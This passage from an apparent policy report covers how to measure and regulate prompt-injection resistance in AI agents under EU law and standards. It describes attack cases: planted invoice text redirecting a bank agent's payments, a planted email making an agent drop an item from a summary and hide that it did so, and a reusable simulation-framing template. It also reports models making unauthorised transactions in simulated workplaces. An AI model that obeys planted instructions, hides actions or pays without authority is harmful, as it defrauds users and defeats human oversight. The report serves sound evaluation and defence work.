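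Assessors can apply the statistics to adaptive attackers by counting whole campaigns instead of single attempts. If ten independent teams each spend two weeks attacking the agent and all fail, the upper bound on a similar team's chance of success is about 26%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 teams, which few assessments would have the budget for. The bound would not apply to a more skilled team or one with six months to attack.

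### What a pass or a failure allows one to say

If 300 attacks on the bank agent all failed, its supplier could truthfully say that the tester drew 300 malicious invoices independently from a named collection, gave them to a named version of the agent with stated settings, and found that none changed the account number in the draft payment. It could add that the agent still prepared a stated share of ordinary invoices correctly. If the attack success rate for that collection were 1% or more, the probability of seeing no successes in 300 attempts would be at most about 5%.

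The supplier could not infer that the agent is "immune to prompt injection", or that 99% of future attacks will fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method for extrapolating from a test to a much larger number of uses, but it assumes that the inputs remain of the same kind, and attackers have good reason to try different kinds.

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". But one reproducible success shows that the attack is possible under the test's conditions, even if every other attempt fails. It doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and it may have depended on access that a real attacker would lack. The tester should therefore repeat the attack, rule out a scoring error and record what the attacker needed.

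On the separate question of how often attacks succeed, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a system that fails 1% of the time with one that fails 0.5% of the time. In 520 attempts, the weaker system would fail about five times on average and the better one between two and three times. A clean result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the system tested is the better one, and even a result with one failure favors that conclusion. When failures are much rarer, at rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, both systems would usually pass, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them, while a single failure is about 26 times as informative.

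### Screening and comparing products

A bounded test can still be worth running. If attacks succeed against a product 5% of the time, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 60 independent attempts will succeed, and at least one of 300 almost certainly will. A bank that rejected every agent that failed would avoid the weakest products at little cost and gain some protection against opportunistic fraudsters, who are likely to copy published attacks rather than develop their own.

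Tests can also rank products that all have weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They broke every model at least once, so a pass-or-fail test would have failed all 13. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, while the reverse was less common, which is evidence that the differences were real.

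A comparison between products is fair only if attackers pursue the same goals, make the same number of attempts and put in equal effort against each one, and the results are scored the same way. The difference must also be large enough to rule out chance. If 3 of 300 attacks succeed against one product and 9 of 300 against another, a bank cannot be confident that the first is better, but it could be if the counts were 3 and 30.

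The choice of attacks also matters. Kaur points out that an attack that defeats good and weak products equally often can't help a tester tell them apart. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign defeats 90% of weak systems and 10% of good ones. If a system withstands one such campaign, the odds that it is weak fall ninefold. To learn as much from a fixed test in which weak systems fail 0.1% of attempts and good ones fail 0.05%, a tester would need about 4,400 attempts without a failure.

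A published set of attacks gradually becomes less useful for telling good products from bad, because suppliers can train their products on it. Assessors therefore have to keep some attacks secret and replace them as they become known.

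## What laws and standards require on prompt injection

An assessor who has measured how often attacks on an agent succeed still needs a criterion for judging the result. The legal criterion is Article 15(5) of the AI Act for high-risk AI systems and Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act for products with digital elements. Both are broad enough to cover prompt injection, but neither mentions it or sets a maximum attack success rate. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but most of the relevant ones are still drafts.

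### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

High-risk AI systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting the system's vulnerabilities. Someone who plants a line in a referral letter to change what an AI medical assistant recommends is making such an attempt. The wording covers direct injection by a legitimate user less clearly. If a loan applicant typed an instruction into a lender's chat window to change their credit score, the lender could argue that it had authorised the applicant to type there, but the better argument is that this authorisation did not extend to changing the score.

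The article also lists attacks specific to AI. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake
- confidentiality attacks
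- model flaws

Of the attacks listed in Article 15(5), prompt injection is closest to adversarial examples. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard written to support that provision, defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, and gives the example of a noise pattern that misleads image recognition. Prompt injection fits imperfectly because a language model that follows a planted instruction may have interpreted the text correctly, rather than misidentifying it as an image classifier does with noise. This makes little legal difference, because the list is not exhaustive and the general duty of resilience covers any attack that exploits a vulnerability.

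It is harder to decide how much resilience is enough. Providers' technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A notified body could therefore reject a hospital assistant whose defences were too weak for a product that can hide a patient's penicillin allergy, but the article sets no figure for it to apply. Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested the system against and that users can expect. An attack success rate would be a natural way to express that level, but the Act doesn't require one.

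### Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act

The bank agent is not a high-risk AI system, so Article 15(5) of the AI Act does not apply to it. If the bank buys the agent as software, Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act applies. Part I of the annex sets requirements for the product, and Part II sets requirements for how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities.

Part I begins with a general duty to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". It then lists 13 specific requirements, from (a) to (m). Several are relevant to prompt injection:

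| Point | Requirement | Application to the bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | No known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product reaches the market | Discussed below |
| (d) | Protection from unauthorised access by appropriate control mechanisms | Limited, because the attacker never logs in |
| (f) | Protection of data, commands and configuration against manipulation the user has not authorised | A planted account number changes payment data without the bank's consent |
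| (j) | Limited attack surfaces, including external interfaces | Fewer sources of untrusted text and fewer tools |
| (k) | Reduced impact of incidents | Payment limits, for example |
| (l) | Recording and monitoring of relevant internal activity | A log of which invoice led to which payment request |

Part II requires the manufacturer to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. The word "effective" gives an assessor grounds to object if the manufacturer has tested the product against only a few old attacks.

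Annex I names only one attack, denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system until it stops working. The omission of prompt injection reflects the European Union's aim to write requirements that are "objective-oriented and technology-neutral".

### Whether the Act bans agents that read untrusted text

Point (a) suggests an argument that would make many agents illegal to sell:

1. A manufacturer may not sell a product with a known exploitable vulnerability.
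2. Susceptibility to prompt injection is a known exploitable vulnerability.
3. Nobody has a complete fix for it.
4. Manufacturers therefore may not sell agents that read untrusted text.

According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), fines for breaching the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The argument would apply to the bank agent, and to the hospital assistant if it is not a medical device.

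The ban is conditional, because the requirements in points (a) to (m) apply "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". Under Article 13, the manufacturer must consider the product's intended purpose, foreseeable use and operating environment in this assessment, and state in it which requirements apply and how the product meets them. If a requirement doesn't apply, the manufacturer must justify this in the technical documentation.

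A manufacturer could argue that this lets it accept a vulnerability whose risk is small. An authority could reply that the assessment determines only whether a requirement is relevant, and that the manufacturer must then meet any relevant requirement in full. Point (a) supports the authority, because it lacks the word "appropriate" found in point (d). But the European Union describes the Act's aim as products with "fewer vulnerabilities", not none, which supports the manufacturer. On either reading, the manufacturer of a payment agent could hardly claim that point (a) was irrelevant to its product.

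**A weakness in the model may not be exploitable in the product.** Article 3(40) defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is broad enough to include a language model's tendency to follow planted instructions, even though there is no programming error to correct.

Article 3(41) is narrower, treating a vulnerability as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Whether a model's weakness is exploitable therefore depends on the product around the model. Suppose the bank agent can pay only accounts that an employee has already approved, and a conventional program enforces this rule. An invoice with a fraudster's account number may still deceive the model, but the fraudster gets no money. If the manufacturer gave the same model an unrestricted payment tool,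 the weakness would be exploitable.

**The Act does not define "known".** People in the field know that language models are susceptible to prompt injection, but a particular manufacturer may not know of any text that defeats its own agent. Security engineers usually reserve "known vulnerability" for specific defects. They know that C programs often contain memory errors, but they don't say a C program has a known vulnerability until someone has found one.

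The comparison with C is only partly reassuring, because prompt injection is more predictable. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 of the defences they attacked, and contestants in CAISI's competition broke all 13 models. A manufacturer that has read those results has good reason to expect a determined attacker to defeat its agent, even if the manufacturer can't predict the wording of the attack.

Still, requiring knowledge of a specific attack is the more workable interpretation. If general knowledge of a type of weakness were enough, the ban would cover much ordinary software. But a manufacturer could avoid learning of specific attacks by testing as little as possible. The duties to assess risks and run effective tests limit this strategy, and a notified body, where one is involved, can look for an attack itself.

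The Act prohibits exploitable vulnerabilities, so a manufacturer does not have to make the model immune if other parts of the product prevent an attacker from achieving anything useful. Partial mitigation is harder to judge. If 1% of malicious invoices succeed, an attacker who can send 100 will probably succeed at least once, and the weakness would be hard to call unexploitable. If the bank reliably blocks the attacker after three suspicious invoices, the chance of a success falls to about 3%. An assessor can take that into account because the Act refers to practical conditions, but the Act does not specify how low the chance has to be.

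The hospital assistant has fewer such safeguards available. A conventional program could check the assistant's summary against the allergies already recorded in the patient's file, but it couldn't easily check for an allergy mentioned only in the free text of the referral letter, which the language model was supposed to read.

The European Commission's product categories are further evidence against a general ban. Browsers with an integrated AI agent are class I products, which manufacturers may sell after the required assessment. These agents constantly read untrusted web pages, so under a general ban the Commission would have described a kind of product that nobody could lawfully sell. This evidence isn't decisive, because the Commission's description cannot override the Act, and a product can belong to a category without complying.

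The argument is much stronger when limited to known, reproducible attacks. A manufacturer that knows of a reproducible attack that causes unauthorised payments or dangerous omissions in normal use has a known exploitable vulnerability, and must deal with it before selling the product. An assessor who demonstrates such an attack can refuse a certificate on this ground without needing a maximum attack success rate.

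According to Mondaq, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities are expected to use the Commission's July 2026 guidance to interpret the Act consistently. The guidance is not binding, so a court may eventually have to decide what counts as "known".

Nannini and colleagues do conclude that some high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the AI Act, but the reason they give is that these agents' behaviour changes over time in ways that nobody can trace.

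### The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity

The draft standard prEN 18282 is intended to spell out what Article 15(5) requires in practice. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026. The German comment period ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Luxembourg's government website Portail Qualité lists it as still under development.

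Only one standard has become harmonised under the AI Act, and it does not cover cybersecurity. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has cited the standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it is presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The presumption does not extend to Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, so an assessor cannot use it to judge how well the provider's product resists prompt injection.

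The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is late. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standardisation bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In response, CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced a temporary fast track. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, they can skip the formal vote and address comments in the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts, with completion planned for the last quarter of 2026. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a reviewer's objection during the enquiry that it neglects agents might not be addressed until the second edition.

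Unlike the Act, the CEN and CENELEC draft mentions prompt injection by name. It defines the direct and indirect forms separately, much as described above, and treats both as attempts to make a system behave contrary to its intended use.

The draft has the provider identify the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then select measures, test them and document the results. The chapter on measures follows the list in Article 15(5), and for most of the attacks it has separate subsections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling them. It covers threats to generative AI, including language models, in a single clause of about a page at most, without those subsections.

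Other clauses may also apply to prompt injection. CEN and CENELEC extend data poisoning to data that a system retrieves or uses while running, which could include a reference document containing planted instructions. They also count extracting a system's hidden instructions as a confidentiality attack, so a customer who tricks a bank's assistant into printing those instructions would be carrying out both a direct prompt injection and a confidentiality attack.

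The testing chapter covers adversarial testing, including the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the test and assumptions about what the attacker knows. It also covers red-team tests and acceptance criteria. This structure is promising because an attack success rate means little unless the tester has specified these things. But adversarial testing is not necessarily adaptive, since running a fixed collection of malicious invoices also counts. The final standard will be much more useful for prompt injection if it requires testers to revise their attacks in response to the product's defences.

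The standard is unlikely to set a common pass mark, because it has to cover everything from credit scoring to medical devices, and the same attack success rate could be tolerable in one product and dangerous in another. Its principles also favour case-by-case judgement. CEN and CENELEC acknowledge that providers cannot eliminate all cybersecurity risks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use alternative measures, provided it justifies them in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense because prompt injection has no complete solution, but the assessor then has to decide whether the justification is good enough.

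The AI Act and the draft standards are particularly weak on agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, none of them uses "agent" as a legal or technical category, although the drafts address some of the problems agents create. The problems prEN 18282 addresses include where to enforce limits on an agent's permissions and the risk of letting it run arbitrary code. The security community has since produced a systematic survey of attacks on agents and a list of the ten main risks in agentic applications, but Nannini and colleagues found that both came too late for the working documents of January 2026. They also cite a report by The Future Society, which predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

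### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI, the third European standardisation organisation, has already finished a standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation, so following the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act.

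The introduction names indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, but none of the provisions mentions it. The examples in the provisions on threat modelling are data poisoning and two attacks on the privacy of training data.

ETSI distinguishes between requirements, marked "shall", and recommendations, marked "should". The difference matters for the bank agent.

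| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs | Make outputs easy for humans to assess |
| Permissions | Grant only those the agent needs on other systems | |
| Inputs | Check and sanitise them | |
| Testing | Developer tests before release, operator before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Test findings | | Share them with the operator |
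| Threats the developer cannot resolve | Inform the operator, who informs users | Describe the risks, possible impact and suggested action |

A supplier could meet ETSI's testing requirement by having its own staff try attacks they choose, and would not have to show the bank the results. The bank would also have to test the agent before deployment, with the supplier's support. ETSI does not require either to use adaptive attacks or to reach a particular success rate.

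The requirement to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is stricter if read literally, because any agent that an attacker has ever deceived would fail it. ETSI evidently expects less, since it acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain" despite the controls. An assessor would have to decide how much resistance is enough, as under Article 15(5).

The duty to disclose unresolved threats is more concrete. The supplier must tell the bank if planted instructions can still redirect payments, and the bank must tell the employees who release payments. The disclosure also creates a record of what the supplier knew. If it describes a specific, reproducible attack, it could help an authority prove that the product had a known exploitable vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act.

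When developers and operators rely on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI also requires them to build and verify technical measures that support that oversight. For the bank agent, this could mean showing the employee any hidden text that the supplier's software found in the invoice. An "approve" button alone would be hard to defend as meeting this requirement.

### Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act

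Some standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are general, and others cover particular kinds of product. IBF Solutions (2026), a consultancy, reports that the first two general standards completed formal approval in October 2026. EN 40000-1-1 defines vocabulary, and EN 40000-1-2 sets out principles for cyber resilience. The European Commission describes the principles as a common framework for managing a product's security from design to decommissioning, which helps manufacturers make their processes more systematic and easier to audit. The principles apply to many kinds of product and include no test for specific attacks on language models.

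Another general draft, prEN 40000-1-3, helps manufacturers set up processes for identifying, managing and mitigating vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, according to CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025). Its enquiry closed in March 2026. The standard could ensure that the bank agent's manufacturer investigates a report of a successful injection, but it would not establish how many attacks the agent resists before anyone makes such a report.

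ETSI is writing the standards for particular products. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) reports that 17 drafts went out for enquiry in August, with final versions expected by December. They set minimum security features, and several require modern cryptography, secure default settings, a list of software components and the ability to update products after sale. Encryption does not stop a model from following an instruction in a correctly encrypted invoice. Updates are more useful against prompt injection because they let the manufacturer improve its defences when attackers find a new technique.

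These drafts cover categories such as browsers, operating systems and firewalls. A browser with an integrated agent would fall under the browser standard, but the bank agent belongs to none of the listed categories, so only the general standards would be available to its manufacturer. Following them would be optional, because the manufacturer of an ordinary product can use internal control without following any standard.

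### International and American documents

ISO/IEC 27090 will provide guidance on security threats to AI systems. In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC still cited it as a draft international standard, and they adapted its definition of data poisoning for their own draft. Because ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, it can help a tester choose attacks, but it sets no requirements for a product to meet.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. A certificate shows that an auditor examined how the organisation manages AI, so it has the same limit as the information security certificates discussed at the start of this report. EN 18286 is tied more closely to the law. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that "quality" in that standard means compliance with the whole AI Act, which regulates product safety. The draft cybersecurity standard mentions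 AI management systems only in an annex of recommended organisational controls.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. In December 2025, it issued a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes for organisations to aim for but does not prescribe how to achieve them. NIST has also proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents.

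CAISI, part of NIST, has gone further by attacking agents, sometimes with attacks developed against a particular model, and publishing the results. Of these official bodies, it has come closest to measuring resistance to prompt injection, but its tests are research and have no pass mark.

| Document | Status | What it asks for | Adaptive testing | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Draft, enquiry in 2026 | Process, controls and tests | Covers adversarial and red-team testing | Covers acceptance criteria; a common figure is unlikely |
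| EN 18286 | Harmonised for Article 17 of the AI Act | Process | No | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025, not harmonised | Process and controls | No | No |
| EN 40000-1-2 | Published November 2026 | Process | No | No |
| prEN 40000-1-3 | Draft, enquiry closed March 2026 | Process | No | No |
| ETSI's 17 product standards | Drafts, final versions due December 2026 | Mainly controls | None reported | None reported |
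| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in May 2026 | Guidance | Not mandatory | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Process | No | No |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Voluntary outcomes | No | No |
| NIST's work on agents | Proposed controls and CAISI research | Controls; CAISI measures results | Used by CAISI | No |

### Process requirements or measured results

The main argument for regulating the process is that attacks change faster than standards. The draft on AI cybersecurity reached public enquiry three years after the Commission's request. In that time, researchers released *AgentDojo*, and Nasr and colleagues broke a dozen published defences. If the committee had chosen a list of attacks at the start, suppliers could have trained their products to resist every one before the standard appeared. A requirement to keep looking for threats also covers attacks not yet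 invented.

Products also differ too much for a single pass mark. A 1% attack success rate might be tolerable for an agent that drafts meeting invitations, but not for one that prepares payments. A fixed threshold could even reduce security if suppliers stopped improving their products once they reached it.

The argument against relying on process is that a product can comply and still be easy to attack. Suppose the supplier of the bank agent follows ETSI's standard. It trains its staff, models threats, limits the agent's permissions, filters invoices and tests the agent with 50 malicious invoices from an old collection. None of the attacks works, and the supplier tells the bank that some risk remains. An auditor could find every required document in order, yet a fraudster who spent an afternoon adjusting the wording might defeat the agent repeatedly. The auditor might criticise the choice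 of tests but would have little basis in the standard for insisting on better ones.

Words such as "appropriate" also make assessments hard to compare. Two notified bodies could examine the same hospital assistant, find the same attack success rate and reach opposite conclusions. The problem is worse under internal control, because the manufacturer chooses the tests and decides whether the results are good enough.

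The speed of change is a good reason not to write a permanent list of attacks into a standard, but a much weaker reason not to require measurement. A standard could specify the testers' skills, access and time, and require them to adapt their attacks to the product. It could also require the manufacturer to report the success rate, the statistical uncertainty and the loss of useful function. The attacks would stay current because each team would use the techniques known at the time. Evaluators under the Common Criteria already do something similar. They rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product it requires, and check whether the product withstands attackers up to a stated level.

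Such tests would be expensive, and results would vary between teams. Someone would still have to decide what success rate is acceptable for a given product. But a bank choosing between two agents, or a notified body deciding on a certificate, would have comparable figures. For now, buyers who want such figures have to negotiate for them or turn to private certification schemes such as AIUC-1.

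## Measured attack success compared with the standards

No standard sets a maximum attack success rate for prompt injection, so an assessor has to judge what is achievable from the figures that AI developers and outside researchers publish. These rates have fallen quickly. In tests from the second half of 2026, an attacker with 15 tries at one of the most resistant language models had, on average, a 2% to 9% chance of success in a given scenario. However, most of the published figures are for models, and a product such as the bank agent can be more or less resistant than the model it uses.

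### Developers' results and Gray Swan's benchmark

Developers publish their results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of indirect injection. OpenAI ran one itself, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and attack success fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. For direct injection, 0.01% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra may do less well against people who attack differently.

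Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks and security tests for AI, carried out the other test. It used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions, in which the attacker's goals included stealing data and making unauthorised payments. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model can therefore have an attack success rate of 0.21% or 8.5%, depending on the attacks and the number of tries.

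Anthropic uses Gray Swan's benchmark too. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for Claude Opus 5 and several other models. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The table gives the chance of success within 15 attempts.

| Model | Reported by Anthropic | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
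| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by seven percentage points. The companies may have used different selections of attacks, and OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models. Comparisons within one column are therefore safer, and a bank should not conclude that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

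Anthropic released its newest large model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows it doing about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test the company reports. The card also warns that, in at least some circumstances, the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as outside evaluators that tested the model before release, but it lists them for the release as a whole, not for prompt injection.

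Results for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 show why a buyer should not treat refusal training as evidence that a model resists prompt injection. The model refused more often than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 when users asked it to do something harmful on a computer, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It was less resistant to injection than either model on Gray Swan's benchmark, but it largely matched Anthropic's best models against the company's adaptive attackers. Most of the tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its own products.

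Gray Swan's benchmark is only partly independent of AI developers. Its attacks came from members of the public, which makes it harder for a developer to choose a test that suits its model. But Gray Swan works closely with the developers. OpenAI describes its test as a collaboration, and AI developers helped sponsor the competition behind an earlier version of the benchmark and received the attacks that had worked on their own models. Training a new model on those attacks would improve its score but might not make it more resistant to new ones.

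The developers' own tests are weaker evidence because developers choose both the attacks and what to publish. VentureBeat reported that the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 had a single section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks against connectors (links between the model and outside services). By September, OpenAI had dropped that test because recent models passed nearly every case. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gives the same reason for building an automated attacker. A supplier could still run the old test and truthfully report an excellent result.

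### The same model in code, in a browser and on a screen

The most informative system cards give separate results for each kind of work. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface using the screen, mouse and keyboard, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the latter figure only to 57.1%.

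Results for graphical interfaces are the closest match available for the bank agent if it logs in to suppliers' websites and clicks through to the invoices. They have little bearing on it if it reads invoices as files and sends payment requests in a fixed format. If the agent's vendor quoted the coding result for the website-based design, the figure would be accurate but would describe a different kind of product.

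Anthropic has separately tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker, which it describes as software that tries and combines techniques already known to work. The attacker made 100 attempts in each environment. When Claude Opus 4.8 could reason at length before acting, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. With reasoning switched off and the safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. A manufacturer building a payment agent on the model would need to find out whether it gets those safeguards. If it doesn't, the relevant success rate could be 31.5% rather than 0.5%.

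No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but this is too little evidence to suggest the problem may be solved, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* does. Even if the scenarios were independent samples of everything an attacker might try, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of scenarios (the 95% upper bound). The result also applies to Anthropic's own browser software. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a weak source because it is a page of machine-written summaries, describes an outsider's attack on the company's coding tool that reportedly worked 80% of the time.

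### The 2026 competition on indirect injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the contest described earlier, in which members of the public successfully attacked all 13 models. Gray Swan ran the contest with the British and American government institutes for AI security and several developers. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes.

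The agent used software tools in 18 of the 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a screen in eight. In each, the attacker controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an e-mail or web page. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and then gave the user an answer that revealed nothing about it. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the action, and a language model judged whether the answer revealed it.

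Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure, which is reasonable if a real attacker has to send every draft to the target, because failed drafts then count as attempts too. But a fraudster who had a copy of the bank agent could practise in private and send only the drafts that worked.

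The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still defeated Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate against every model, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Counting only attacks that stay hidden lowers the measured success rate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts led to the harmful action, and the final answer concealed it in about half of those cases. With Opus 4.5, which was more resistant, the answer concealed the action in only about a quarter of the cases where it occurred. A bank that loses money as soon as a payment goes out would care about the rate of all harmful actions, but a bank whose employee reads the agent's answer before releasing the payment would have some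 reason to use the rate of concealed ones.

Many successful attacks were variations on a few ideas. One participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An assessor estimating how much independent evidence a test contains should count the 63 successful texts based on this template as one family of attacks. An attacker may need to make only minor changes to reuse a text developed for one product against another.

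Attack success rates vary between tests, but some of the differences between developers recur. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a listing of results from another benchmark in May 2026, gives attack success rates of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's model again does best and Google's worst, though every figure is higher than in the competition. Both sets of results now describe older models.

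### The 2025 studies and what followed

Most of the methods behind these tests date from 2025. In CAISI's study of agent hijacking, described earlier, repeated attempts and attacks written for a particular model both raised the success rate. System cards now commonly report results for several numbers of attempts, which are much more useful than the single percentages they replaced.

The ART benchmark came from Gray Swan's earlier agent red-teaming competition, which collected attacks from large numbers of public participants. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rival models had rates of up to 92%.

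*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, covers a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It gives an attack success rate on the ART benchmark of 0.1% for one attempt over 19 scenarios, and close to zero after 100 attempts. But in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, 5.9% of attempts against the same model succeeded. The tasks differ, so the attacker cannot explain the whole gap. An assessor who saw only the ART result would have judged the model far more secure than it was in a browser.

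The adaptive re-test of published defences by Nasr and colleagues remains the clearest warning against relying on old tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added automated adaptive attackers to their own testing. Because the developer builds and controls these attackers, their failure to break a system is weaker evidence of its security than the failure of a skilled outsider with the same access.

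### Evidence from finance and health care

Few of these tests resemble the work of the two example products. The public competition comes closest, because its tool-using agents included some in finance and health care. Attacks on tool-using agents succeeded most often, at an average rate of 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a screen and 2.51% for coding agents. The 4.82% average covers all 18 tool-use scenarios, including shopping and home automation, so it is not a rate for banks or hospitals.

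One e-mail scenario is a good model for the hospital assistant. A user asks the agent to check for urgent messages, and a planted message tells the agent to mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack that Dziemian and colleagues show, the user gets a normal-looking summary and has no reason to suspect anything. An instruction to leave a penicillin allergy out of a referral summary has the same structure.

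The banking tasks in *AgentDojo* resemble the bank agent's work more closely, but attacks in that suite do not have to stay hidden from the user. The suite therefore does not show how often an employee who saw the agent's final answer would catch the fraud.

A newer benchmark, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, covers longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and examines health care separately. The attackers try to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate systems. PromptArmor claims higher attack success rates than any other benchmark on models from every leading provider, and says no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company works in AI security, so it benefits commercially if buyers consider models vulnerable. An assessor could reasonably use the benchmark's scenarios but should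 repeat the measurements.

Agents can also make wrong payments without a prompt injection. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%.

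Given those figures, an assessor testing the bank agent needs a comparison group of similar invoices without the attack. If the agent sends a payment to the wrong account after reading a doctored invoice, the planted text may not be the cause. Without the comparison, the assessor could mistake ordinary errors for successful injections, or the reverse.

### Three results and the requirements

The gap between measurement and regulation is what an attacker can still achieve against a product that complies with the law. Three products that share a weakness with the systems tested illustrate this gap, assuming that the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act already applied.

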